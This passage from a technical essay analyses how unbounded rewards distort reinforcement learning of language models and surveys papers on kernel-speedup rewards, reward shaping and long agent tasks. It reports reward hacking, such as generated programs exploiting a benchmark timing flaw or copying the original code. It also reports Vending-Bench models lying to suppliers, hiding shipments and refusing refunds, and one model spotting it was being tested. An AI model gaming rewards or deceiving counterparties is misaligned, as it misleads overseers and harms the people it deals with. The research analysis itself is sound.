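Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that replacing the mean with a robust estimate isn't enough to fix the problem. In the group of programs, a robust estimate would stay near 1.5. But if the divisor is still the root-mean-square distance from that estimate, the outlier makes the divisor very large. The outlier's advantage then approaches $\sqrt{G}$, which is 4 here, and all the others shrink to about 0.

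Their method first computes a robust reference. It splits the rewards into blocks, finds a center for each block with a smooth relative of the Huber loss, and combines the centers in a way that wastes less data than taking their median. It then compresses each answer's distance $u$ from the reference before computing the spread:

$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}}$$

Small distances hardly change, and no distance counts as more than $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$ and a reference of 1.5, the programs with speedups of 1, 2 and 120 get advantages of about −0.9, 0.9 and 2.

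Li, Tian and colleagues tested this on saved rewards, without retraining a model. They took 5,000 groups of 16 answers scored by a learned reward model, shifted one reward at a time, and measured how much of the difference among the other 15 advantages remained. They expressed the shifts in standard deviations of all the saved rewards. One such standard deviation is about seven times the typical spread within a group, so a shift of 4 standard deviations is about 28 times that spread.

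| Advantage estimate | Contrast kept, shift of 4 | Contrast kept, shift of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group normalization | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Robust reference, full distances | not given | 3.5% |
| Robust reference, compressed distances | 52.9% | 52.0% |

The full method still loses about half the contrast. With $\kappa = 1$, the outlier can count for a distance of 1, about six times the usual spread within a group. A smaller $\kappa$ would preserve more of the contrast but would also compress real differences between answers.

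The training results are less clear evidence about outlier rewards because the complete method also makes each answer's likelihood ratio less sensitive to a few unusual tokens. Li, Tian and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with the learned reward and compared the method with GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Over three runs per setting, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 1.0 point with reward protection alone, 2.2 points with ratio protection alone, and 4.0 points with both.

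The complete method still gained 2.1 points with a right-or-wrong reward, which can't be extreme. Much of the improvement in training therefore probably has little to do with extreme rewards.

### Bounded rewards in training from human feedback

A designer can also bound rewards from a learned reward model before they reach the training algorithm. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend a reward that has a maximum, rises quickly at first, and then levels off. They argue that very high scores often no longer reflect better answers, and that large rewards make the critic's task harder.

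Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score $r$ of the model's answer with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of an answer from the model before reinforcement learning:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer. An equal score gives 0.5, a score 1 point higher gives 0.73, and a score 3 points higher gives 0.95. A score 200 points higher gives practically 1, so one absurd score can exceed an ordinary answer's reward by at most 0.5. The curve is steepest at a score difference of 0, where training starts. A maximum reward also rules out the construction behind catastrophic Goodhart, which needs ever larger errors.

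The main comparison used the small model Gemma2-2B, trained with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the trained model's answers against those from before reinforcement learning, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores out of 10 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
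|---|---|---|
| None (model before reinforcement learning) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score standardized with running statistics | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Average of several reward models' weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
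| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping failed completely here, probably because its interval moved with the scores. As the model learned to inflate its scores, the running mean rose and the upper limit rose with it, so there was no fixed maximum to keep the scores from rising. Standardizing has a similar weakness because it always rewards a score above the current average, however high that average is.

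Fu and colleagues tested the first principle more directly by capping the raw score at fixed values. Lower caps reduced reward hacking, and so did raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. The main comparison used a penalty of only 0.005, so the collapse with raw scores partly reflects weak regularization.

To test the second principle, the researchers moved the steep part of the curve to higher scores. Training was slow at first, and reward hacking followed once the scores reached the steep part. A sigmoid centered on a reference answer did much better than an uncentered one, and a single reference per prompt worked about as well as ten.

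None of this requires heavy-tailed scores, and measurements on other reward models mostly found light tails. The reward model's preference matched the judge's up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, higher scores were a less reliable sign of quality. PAR seems to help by weakening the incentive to raise scores above this point, well before they become statistical outliers.

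On a second dataset, a different judge (GPT-5-nano) compared PAR with raw scores on four base models. With raw scores and PPO, the win rate fell to zero on Gemma2-9B and collapsed on Llama3.1-8B, while PAR kept it above 0.6 on Llama3.1-8B. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores caused no collapse and PAR made little difference. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the comparisons and preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the judge's 68.5%.

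PAR's effect was smaller under GRPO. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, while PAR ended near 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better than PAR (0.84 against 0.81). Fu and colleagues take the weaker effect as support for their view that PAR works largely by stabilizing the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. Group normalization may also explain it. If half the answers in a group score 3 points above the reference and half score 4, PAR gives them rewards of only 0.95 and 0.98. GRPO then divides by the group's spread and turns these rewards into −1 and 1, the same values it would produce from the raw scores. This undoes PAR's flattening of high scores, so the flattening no longer protects the model.

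The paper also proves that bounded rewards limit the variance of the return to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At the discount factor in its main experiments, 0.999, this limit is one million, so it does little to explain why the critic is stable. But the shaped reward lies between 0 and 1 and arrives only once, at the end of the answer, so its variance can't exceed 1/4, apart from the KL penalty.

PAR's main benefit was that it maintained a model's quality for longer during training. Over a second pass through the data, PAR held its win rate while the two closest competing methods declined, so a developer using PAR has more time to stop before quality falls. PAR hardly raised the win rate of the best checkpoint, and direct preference optimization, which trains on the preference data without a separate reward signal, was often as good or better.

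### Code speed as a reward

Speedup is the original program's running time divided by the new program's, so it has no fixed ceiling. Researchers have studied speedup as a reward mainly with kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). KernelBench, the standard benchmark, contains 250 tasks written in the machine-learning library PyTorch. For each one, a model has to write a faster program with the same output.

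*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with GRPO on these tasks. (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs.) The prompts included earlier programs with their speedups, so the model could compare them before writing a new one. The final speedups had a median of 1.42, a mean of 3.12 and a maximum of 120. Without the fastest program, the mean would be 2.65.

Some of the large values are real, but arise mainly because the original program was easy to speed up. In one task, the original performed a full matrix multiplication although one of the matrices had nonzero entries only on its diagonal. Skipping the unnecessary work made the program 64 times faster.

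Other large values were false. In the first training run, 82 of the 250 generated programs exploited a flaw in the benchmark's timing that left part of their work unmeasured. The reported average speedup was 18, compared with 3.12 for the final model. Li, Wang and colleagues corrected the timing and added a second model to inspect programs whose reward jumped.

They also made the measurements more robust. Each program ran repeatedly for 30 minutes on its own GPU, and they summarized the results with a median of means over seven groups. This estimator suits repeated timings of the same program because a rare extreme value there is almost certainly noise, whereas one among different programs may be a discovery. If a speedup exceeded 3 or twice the previous record, they measured it again on another GPU and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. Such checks can reject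 false outliers and keep real ones, which no rule based only on the size of the reward can do.

Finally, they clipped the rewards:

$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\; -1.5,\; 1.5\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. They chose 1.5 because they consider a program 1.5 times as fast as the PyTorch original a significant improvement already. But the formula clips standardized rewards, so the limit lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the speedup it corresponds to depends on the data. In a group with eight speedups of 1 and eight of 2, the limit is a speedup of 2.25. If one of the 2s becomes 120, the limit rises to about 52.

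GRPO then normalizes the clipped rewards within each group, which weakens the clip further. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from that same group, the clip cuts the outlier in the example from 3.87 to 1.5, and the second normalization raises it back to 3.87. The programs with speedups of 1 and 2 end up at −0.30 and −0.21, hardly further apart than with no clip. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ came from a broader set of rewards, the clip would separate these two programs better, but the outlier would still end up near its limit.

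### When a rare hack is the only success

A reward can be an outlier in its group without being large. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 0 for an incorrect program and 0.3 plus the speedup for a correct one, with no cap. In early experiments with smaller models, such as one with 7 billion parameters, almost none of the generated kernels were correct, but some programs received a reward by copying the PyTorch original instead of implementing the kernel.

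A copy has a speedup of about 1 and so a reward of about 1.3. If the other 15 programs in the group fail, its advantage is 3.87, the same as a program with a speedup of 120 would get. Baronio and colleagues concluded that such hacks were "disproportionately reinforced due to advantage normalization". They didn't test this by switching normalization off, but the arithmetic supports their conclusion. Capping the reward would not help, because 1.3 is already modest. Compressing the distances between rewards would not help much either, since the single success would still get an advantage of nearly 4.

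They switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, so that legitimate successes would be less rare. That model also found shortcuts, such as rewriting only the easy operations and leaving the slow ones in PyTorch, so they gave a reward of 0 to any program that still used PyTorch's own operations.

In the final training run, each task had 16 attempts with four successive versions each, and the researchers normalized rewards across all 64 programs. The normalized reward for a single success is then at most $\sqrt{63} \approx 7.9$. Larger groups therefore give a rare hack more weight when it occurs, but they are also more likely to contain a legitimate success. Long training eventually made the model produce nonsense. A KL penalty slowed learning without preventing this, but strict gradient-norm clipping and a different weighting of long answers delayed it.

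When the model had only one try per program, its reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. Baronio and colleagues observed that it concentrated on correct programs and avoided risky optimizations. Group normalization favors the same choice in the running example, even without a cap. But it can't be the only reason a model avoids risk, because RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's spread, also learned to copy the original program in the program-speed task of Ramasubramanian and colleagues.

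### Milestones, logarithms and caps

The largest reported effect of changing a speedup reward comes from Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*. They trained a model with 230 billion parameters to write kernels over many rounds of testing and revision. Because some operations are much easier to speed up than others, they considered raw speedup a poor measure of the quality of the code, and replaced it with milestones:

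- −1 if the program is incorrect;
- 1 if it is correct;
- 2 if it also takes at least about 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch;
- 3 if it beats PyTorch's automatic compiler by the same margin as well.

They also trained a version with the raw speedup over the compiler as the reward for correct programs and −1 for incorrect ones.

| Result on KernelBench | Milestones | Raw speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 98.8% | 96.8% |
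| Faster than ordinary PyTorch | 98.4% | 90.4% |
| Faster than the compiler | 96.8% | 60.4% |
| Geometric-mean speedup over the compiler | 2.11 | 1.25 |

CUDA Agent used PPO with a critic rather than GRPO, so there was no group normalization to limit the effect of a very large speedup or put easy and hard tasks on a common scale. Extreme rewards may well have damaged the raw-speedup version. But besides capping the reward, the milestones removed small timing differences, gave easy and hard tasks the same maximum, and changed how much a correct program earns compared with an incorrect one. A version with capped or logarithmic speedups would have separated some of these effects, but the ablation compares only raw speedups and milestones.

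The measures of success also suit the milestones. Reaching the highest milestone is almost the same as being faster than the compiler, the measure on which the gap was widest. Extreme successes also have little effect on a geometric mean. Among 250 programs, one with a speedup of 120 instead of 1 raises the geometric mean by only 2%, but adds 0.48 to the ordinary mean, which is closer to what training on the raw reward maximizes. Even so, it's striking that the model that earned no extra reward beyond a 5% improvement had the higher geometric-mean speedup. This is probably because it made reliable gains on hard tasks and the evaluation counted the fastest program from each attempt.

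Dai and colleagues also point out that CUDA-L1's training and test tasks were the same, so its speedups do not show how well the model would do on new tasks. CUDA Agent trained on 6,000 other tasks, after a filter had removed any that closely resembled KernelBench's.

A capped logarithm keeps some incentive to go beyond a milestone. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels for GPUs from the chipmaker AMD. A program earned 0.4 if it compiled and another 1.0 if it was correct. For a speedup $s$ of at least 1, it also earned

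$$\min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\; 1.5\right)$$

A speedup of 2 adds 0.375, and a speedup of 4 or more adds the maximum of 1.5. Because of the square, moving from 2 to 4 earns three times as much as moving from 1 to 2, which encourages more ambitious programs up to the cap.

They report that the exact cap made little difference and that speedups during training usually stayed well below it. A limit that rewards seldom reach can't have much effect, so the test is weak evidence about training runs in which extreme speedups are common.

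Liu and colleagues also subtracted the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, because many early groups contained only failures or nearly equal rewards. The difference between two advantages then equals the difference between the two rewards, regardless of the rest of the group. With uncapped rewards, this would also restore the right order in the running example, but a speedup of 120 would have an advantage above 100. The cap makes it safe to leave out the division, but it also means that all speedups above 4 are treated alike.

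Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, keep both the cap and the division. Their reward includes $\log_2 s$, where $s$ is the speedup, clipped to between −0.5 and 4 (a speedup of 16) so that extreme results do not dominate. They then normalize the rewards within groups of 16 programs. The total reward also includes a learned score for the structure of the code. The published formula sets no limit on that score, so an outlier could still enter through it.

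The next table applies these rules to the earlier group, which has eight speedups of 1, seven of 2 and one of 120. It leaves out two parts of Mahmud and colleagues' reward, the structure score and a small penalty for unsteady running times. The CUDA-L1 values are based on the assumption that its clip uses the group's own statistics.

| Rule | Speedup 1 | Speedup 2 | Speedup 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
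| Raw speedup, group normalization (Kevin) | −0.27 | −0.24 | 3.87 |
| Normalize, clip, normalize again (Li, Wang and colleagues) | −0.30 | −0.21 | 3.87 |
| Robust reference of 1.5, compressed distances (Li, Tian and colleagues) | −0.89 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| Clipped logarithm, group normalization (Mahmud and colleagues) | −0.70 | 0.32 | 3.37 |
| Capped squared logarithm, no division (Liu and colleagues) | −0.26 | 0.12 | 1.24 |

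A program that doubles the speed gets a positive advantage only under the last three rules, which either limit the outlier before computing the spread or do not divide by the spread. Clipping after the division comes too late, because the outlier has already made the other answers' advantages nearly equal.

The rules that cap the speedup also favor reliable programs over rare, very large speedups. Suppose one approach always doubles the speed, while another leaves it unchanged 99 times in 100 and otherwise makes the program far faster. Under the milestones, the clipped logarithm and the capped squared logarithm, the first approach gets a higher average reward, however fast the rare program is. That suits a developer who will run the first program the model writes, but one who keeps only the fastest of many would do better with the second approach and an objective such as TailRL.

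## Observations of long tasks: what open-ended rewards do over many steps

In most of the language-model experiments so far, the model received its reward soon after doing the work. An agent that runs a business or does errands in a simulated house acts many times before anyone can tell whether it did well. The length of the task determines how much a late reward counts and, if rewards keep growing, whether their sum is finite. Designers of long tasks are also tempted to add small rewards along the way, which can dominate training.

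### What a discount factor does to a late prize

Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives after $n$ steps by $\gamma^n$. The table shows the effect on a reward 1,000 steps away.

| | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of a prize of 200 | 0.009 | 74 |
| Prize worth as much as a reward of 1 now | about 23,000 | 2.7 |
| Prize worth as much as a reward of 1 at each of the 1,000 steps | about 2.3 million | about 1,720 |
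| Growth per step at which the sum of rewards becomes infinite | 1.01% | 0.10% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent with perfect knowledge would give up the prize of 200 for a reward of 0.01 now. Normalization and robust estimators can't correct this, because the return they work on includes almost none of the prize's value. The same short-sightedness probably affected the Time Pilot result on Atari. A discount factor of 0.999 makes the prize count in the return, but it also raises the value of a constant reward of 1 from 100 to 1,000, so a critic's range may need to change.

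The effect of discounting also depends on what counts as a step. If a language agent takes 50 turns of 200 tokens each and its training algorithm applies a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a reward at the end keeps only 0.0045% of its value. Applying the same factor per turn would leave 95%.

The last row of the table concerns rewards that compound. If the reward starts at 1 and grows by a fraction $g$ per step, the discounted sum is

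$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1+g)^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1+g)} \quad \text{if } \gamma(1+g) < 1$$

and infinite otherwise. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the sum is about 917 for growth of 0.9% and 10,000 for growth of 1%. At 1.02% it is infinite. A critic that misjudges the growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point can therefore be wrong about the value by a factor of ten. Raising the discount factor to make late prizes count also lowers the growth rate at which this trouble begins.

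Real tasks end, so the total reward is finite, but it can still be large. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, a reward that starts at 1 and grows 1% per step adds up to about 2.1 million, with 63% of it arriving in the last 100 steps. At 1.1% growth, the total would be 5.1 million. The decisions that set the growth rate may come at the start, long before the rewards by which they can be judged. If the growth rate also varies by chance, the average total can be far above the typical one, as in the non-ergodic coin game.

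It makes sense to choose the discount factor based on how long the important outcomes take to arrive, before choosing a reward scale. Suppose a video service trains a recommender with a reward of 1 for each minute watched and 200 when the viewer renews a subscription 1,000 recommendations later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per recommendation, the renewal counts the same as about half a second of watching. With 0.999, it counts the same as about 74 minutes, but clipping rewards at 1 would cut that to about 22 seconds. These figures are calculated from the discounting formula for a hypothetical case and do not describe how any company trains its system.

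### A small bonus that took over training

Early in training on a long task, an agent may fail every attempt, so designers add small rewards for individual steps. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a bonus of this kind that looks safe on paper. The agents were Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, each agent had up to 50 steps to complete a task, for a reward of 10 on success and 0 on failure. At every step it also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A rule-based checker gave each prediction a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1, and the agent received a reward for the change in that score:

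$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Over an episode, all the scores in these changes cancel except the first and last, so the bonuses total at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

With GRPO and groups of four attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34.4% after 25 training steps, then declined and was zero from step 85 onward. By then the model's predictions were always right, and every episode ran to the 50-step limit without completing the task. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 40.6% and reached zero at training step 65, and the smallest model reached zero at step 30. The paper's title refers to the old puzzle of why agents that minimize surprise don't retreat to a dark room where nothing unexpected happens.

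Dividing by the standard deviation caused the collapse. When all four attempts fail, their task rewards are equal, so the only differences come from the bonus and a similarly small penalty for invalid actions. The training code also compared single steps instead of whole episodes, with up to 200 steps in a group. If two of those steps have a reward of 0.1, two have −0.1 and the other 196 have 0, the standard deviation is 0.014 and the four nonzero advantages are about ±7. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the rewards and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, so the advantages are the same. Wang measured advantages of about 7 to 9 at $\lambda$ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs collapsed. The limit on the episode's total did not prevent this because the algorithm never used that total.

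Removing one ingredient at a time confirms this explanation. The table gives the average success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model over the last six checks of each run.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 49.5% |
| Bonus | 1.0% |
| Bonus, without the groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
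| Random bonus with the same variance | 23.4% |

Without the division, the bonus neither helped nor hurt. The random bonus, which the agent could not influence, cut the success rate by more than half, but not to zero. Amplified noise wastes updates, while an amplified bonus that the agent can influence gives it something to pursue instead of the task.

The collapse was also hard to reverse. Reducing $\lambda$ slowly to zero failed because the decline began while $\lambda$ was still 0.068. Turning off the division 70 steps after one run collapsed left its success rate at zero in all 11 later checks. Withdrawing the bonus early, while it still seemed to be helping, prevented the collapse, and that run finished at 40.1%.

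A bonus can dominate whenever the task scores in a group vary less than the bonus does, not only when a group has no successes. In WebShop, a simulated online store where each purchase scores anywhere between 0 and 1, the same bonus held learning back from the start with a small catalog and led to a collapse after about 60 steps with a catalog of 1.18 million products.

Most of these results come from one run per setting, with a quarter of the usual training, so the difference between 49.5% and 51.6% could easily be noise. A fall to zero is far too large to be noise, and it happened in all eleven ALFWorld and WebShop runs that kept the bonus and the ordinary division, including runs with groups of 8 and 16. In a third, synthetic environment, where success rates were already near zero, training stalled instead.

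The findings support checking how much of the spread within each group comes from the bonus, since its size relative to the task reward is a poor guide. They also support leaving out the division when most attempts fail. A lower limit on the divisor, like DreamerV3's, was not tested here but should also work, because a bonus of 0.1 would stay at 0.1. Designers who leave out the division should probably also cap task rewards that can be extreme, as Liu and colleagues did with kernel speedups.

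Wang also used the correct predictions as an extra training target instead of a reward. With this target, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate averaged 60.9% over three runs, but training it to reproduce shuffled or random text worked at least as well, so the benefit did not come from the content of the predictions. With the largest model, two of three runs that used the correct predictions still ended at zero.

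### When rewards hardly vary

Near-equal rewards can also damage an agent's reasoning without a bonus. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted training prompts into six equal groups by how much the rewards varied between attempts at the same prompt, then measured two parts of the gradient. The part from rewards grew with the variance, while the part from regularization (a KL penalty and a term that encourages random behavior) was about the same in all six groups. When rewards hardly vary, regularization therefore has more influence on the update than the task does.

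Regularization works the same way whatever a prompt asks for. Wang and colleagues argue that it pushes models toward "template collapse", in which the reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the task. Entropy, a measure of randomness that developers often monitor, can stay high throughout such a collapse. A better check is to find which prompt in a batch makes a piece of reasoning most likely. If the reasoning does not depend on its prompt, this check would identify the right one out of 64 only 1.56% of the time. A related measure correlated at 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.14.

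The paper's derivation subtracts the group's mean from the rewards to get the advantages, but does not divide by the standard deviation. The reward part of the gradient then cannot exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards, so it shrinks toward zero as the rewards become equal. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this effect, even if the small differences in reward are pure luck. The paper describes the reward gradients of the least varied prompts both as nearly vanishing and as substantial but almost useless. One would expect the second description to hold when the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, and the random bonus on household tasks shows how harmful such noise can be.

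The proposed remedy ranks the prompts by reward variance before each update and keeps only the highest-ranked ones that together account for a chosen share of the total variance. Wang and colleagues report better performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution.

With open-ended rewards, the same filter could discard nearly all the prompts. Suppose there are 64 coding tasks with 16 attempts each, and for each task half the programs have a speedup of 1 and half a speedup of 2. If one program's measured speedup is 120 instead of 2, the variance in its group is about 880, compared with 0.27 in the others. That group accounts for 98% of the total variance, so a filter that keeps 90% of the variance would keep only that group. If the filter used the base-2 logarithm of the speedup, the group's share would fall to about 14%. These figures come from a calculation rather than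 an experiment. A designer can easily check for the problem by counting the prompts the filter keeps.

### Goals with a target and goals with diminishing returns

Unlike these training studies, behavioral tests show how a finished model acts when its prompt contains an open-ended goal. The models in the remaining tests received their goals in the prompt and were not trained on the rewards or money they earned, so their behavior is not evidence of what training on such rewards would do.

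In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, control four simple simulations. Each model ran each simulation ten times for 100 steps. After every step, the model received its rewards as text, with a separate number for each objective.

In the simplest test, each model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. Both models mostly succeeded. A harder version had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. The model earned 1 for each unit it added to a quantity, but once a quantity was more than 10 away from its target, the penalty was 10 times the distance. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both quantities at first, then began adding more and more to the second. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at once, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. For that step, the model received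 325 for the added units and lost about 110,000 to the penalty.

In a third test, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals. Each total had a logarithmic reward, so returns diminished as it grew, and there was a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first total from step 11 on. By the end, 10 more units would have earned 6.3 in the neglected total and 0.9 in the favored one, and the imbalance penalty was 460 per step. In their summary of these experiments, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that an explicit hint to balance the totals notably improved performance, but some runs still failed.

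In the fourth test, which involved harvesting a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the resource to regrow well, and GPT-4o mini took too little.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose interpret the failures as a drift toward unlimited maximization of a single objective. But the models were not maximizing the rewards they received, since they gave up far more than they gained. The researchers also suggest that a model may continue the pattern of its recent actions, which fits a run in which the amount repeatedly rose by 5. The published examples aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, because they come from selected runs without overall failure rates, and no test gave a model a single quantity to increase without limit for comparison.

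These tests show that targets and diminishing returns in a reward don't guarantee moderate behavior. A limit that the environment enforces is more dependable. In the third test, the limit of 10 units per step kept the favored total below 1,100 even in the run that went wrong. Both models in the tests date from 2024, so applying this reason for limits to current models is an extrapolation.

### Money as the score

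Money is closer to an open-ended reward. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with \$500. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a \$2 daily fee. According to its prompt, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

Early models often failed to stay on task for that long. In the original version of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went off course. The models forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not clearly coincide with a model's context window filling up.

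Current models do much better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages over six runs, along with the conduct that the company found:

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | \$15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | \$14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | \$10,537 | lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments |
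| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$9,235 | lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

The balance has no formal maximum, but the models still earn far less than the simulation allows. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about \$63,000 in a year, roughly four times the best model's result.

The results also show that a common discount factor would suit this task poorly. Growing \$500 to \$15,515 in a year is growth of about 0.94% per day. At a discount factor of 0.99 per day, \$15,515 at the end of the year is worth about \$396 at the start, less than the \$500 the model already has. A developer who wanted to train an agent for the final balance would need a discount factor much closer to 1, or no discounting.

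Some of the lies involved deliberate calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying \$1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid \$1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose.

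The model with the highest balance never lied, so an open-ended money goal doesn't always produce deception. The results also don't show that the goal caused the deception in the other three models. Showing that would require comparable runs with a limited goal, such as reaching \$5,000, or with a prompt that ruled out false statements. The score didn't discourage lying, and the matched false price saved the model money. Based on how policy-gradient updates work, training a model on the final balance would tend to reinforce any lies that had raised it. This is an extrapolation, but it is reason enough to check conduct separately from profit.

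A model's behavior in a simulation may also depend on whether it identifies the simulation as a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. It recognized the benchmark, recalled details of the original paper, and suspected that supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints were part of the test. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices. The article does not establish that the model's suspicion caused this cautious behavior.

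In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested the same kind of goal in the real world, where models came up with their own businesses and competed to make the most profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with \$1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost between \$18 and \$503.

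GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of \$89, although it made no sales. Claude's businesses made 11 sales and lost \$203 on average, and Gemini's made one sale and lost \$256. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three. Within 77 hours, a new business is certain to have startup costs, but most of its possible income would come later, so ranking by profit favors inactivity.

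Fifteen businesses are also too few to measure rare successes. If one new business in 100 eventually earned a fortune, a sample of 15 would contain no such business 86% of the time. In those samples, a model good at finding such opportunities would look no better than one that had done little work.
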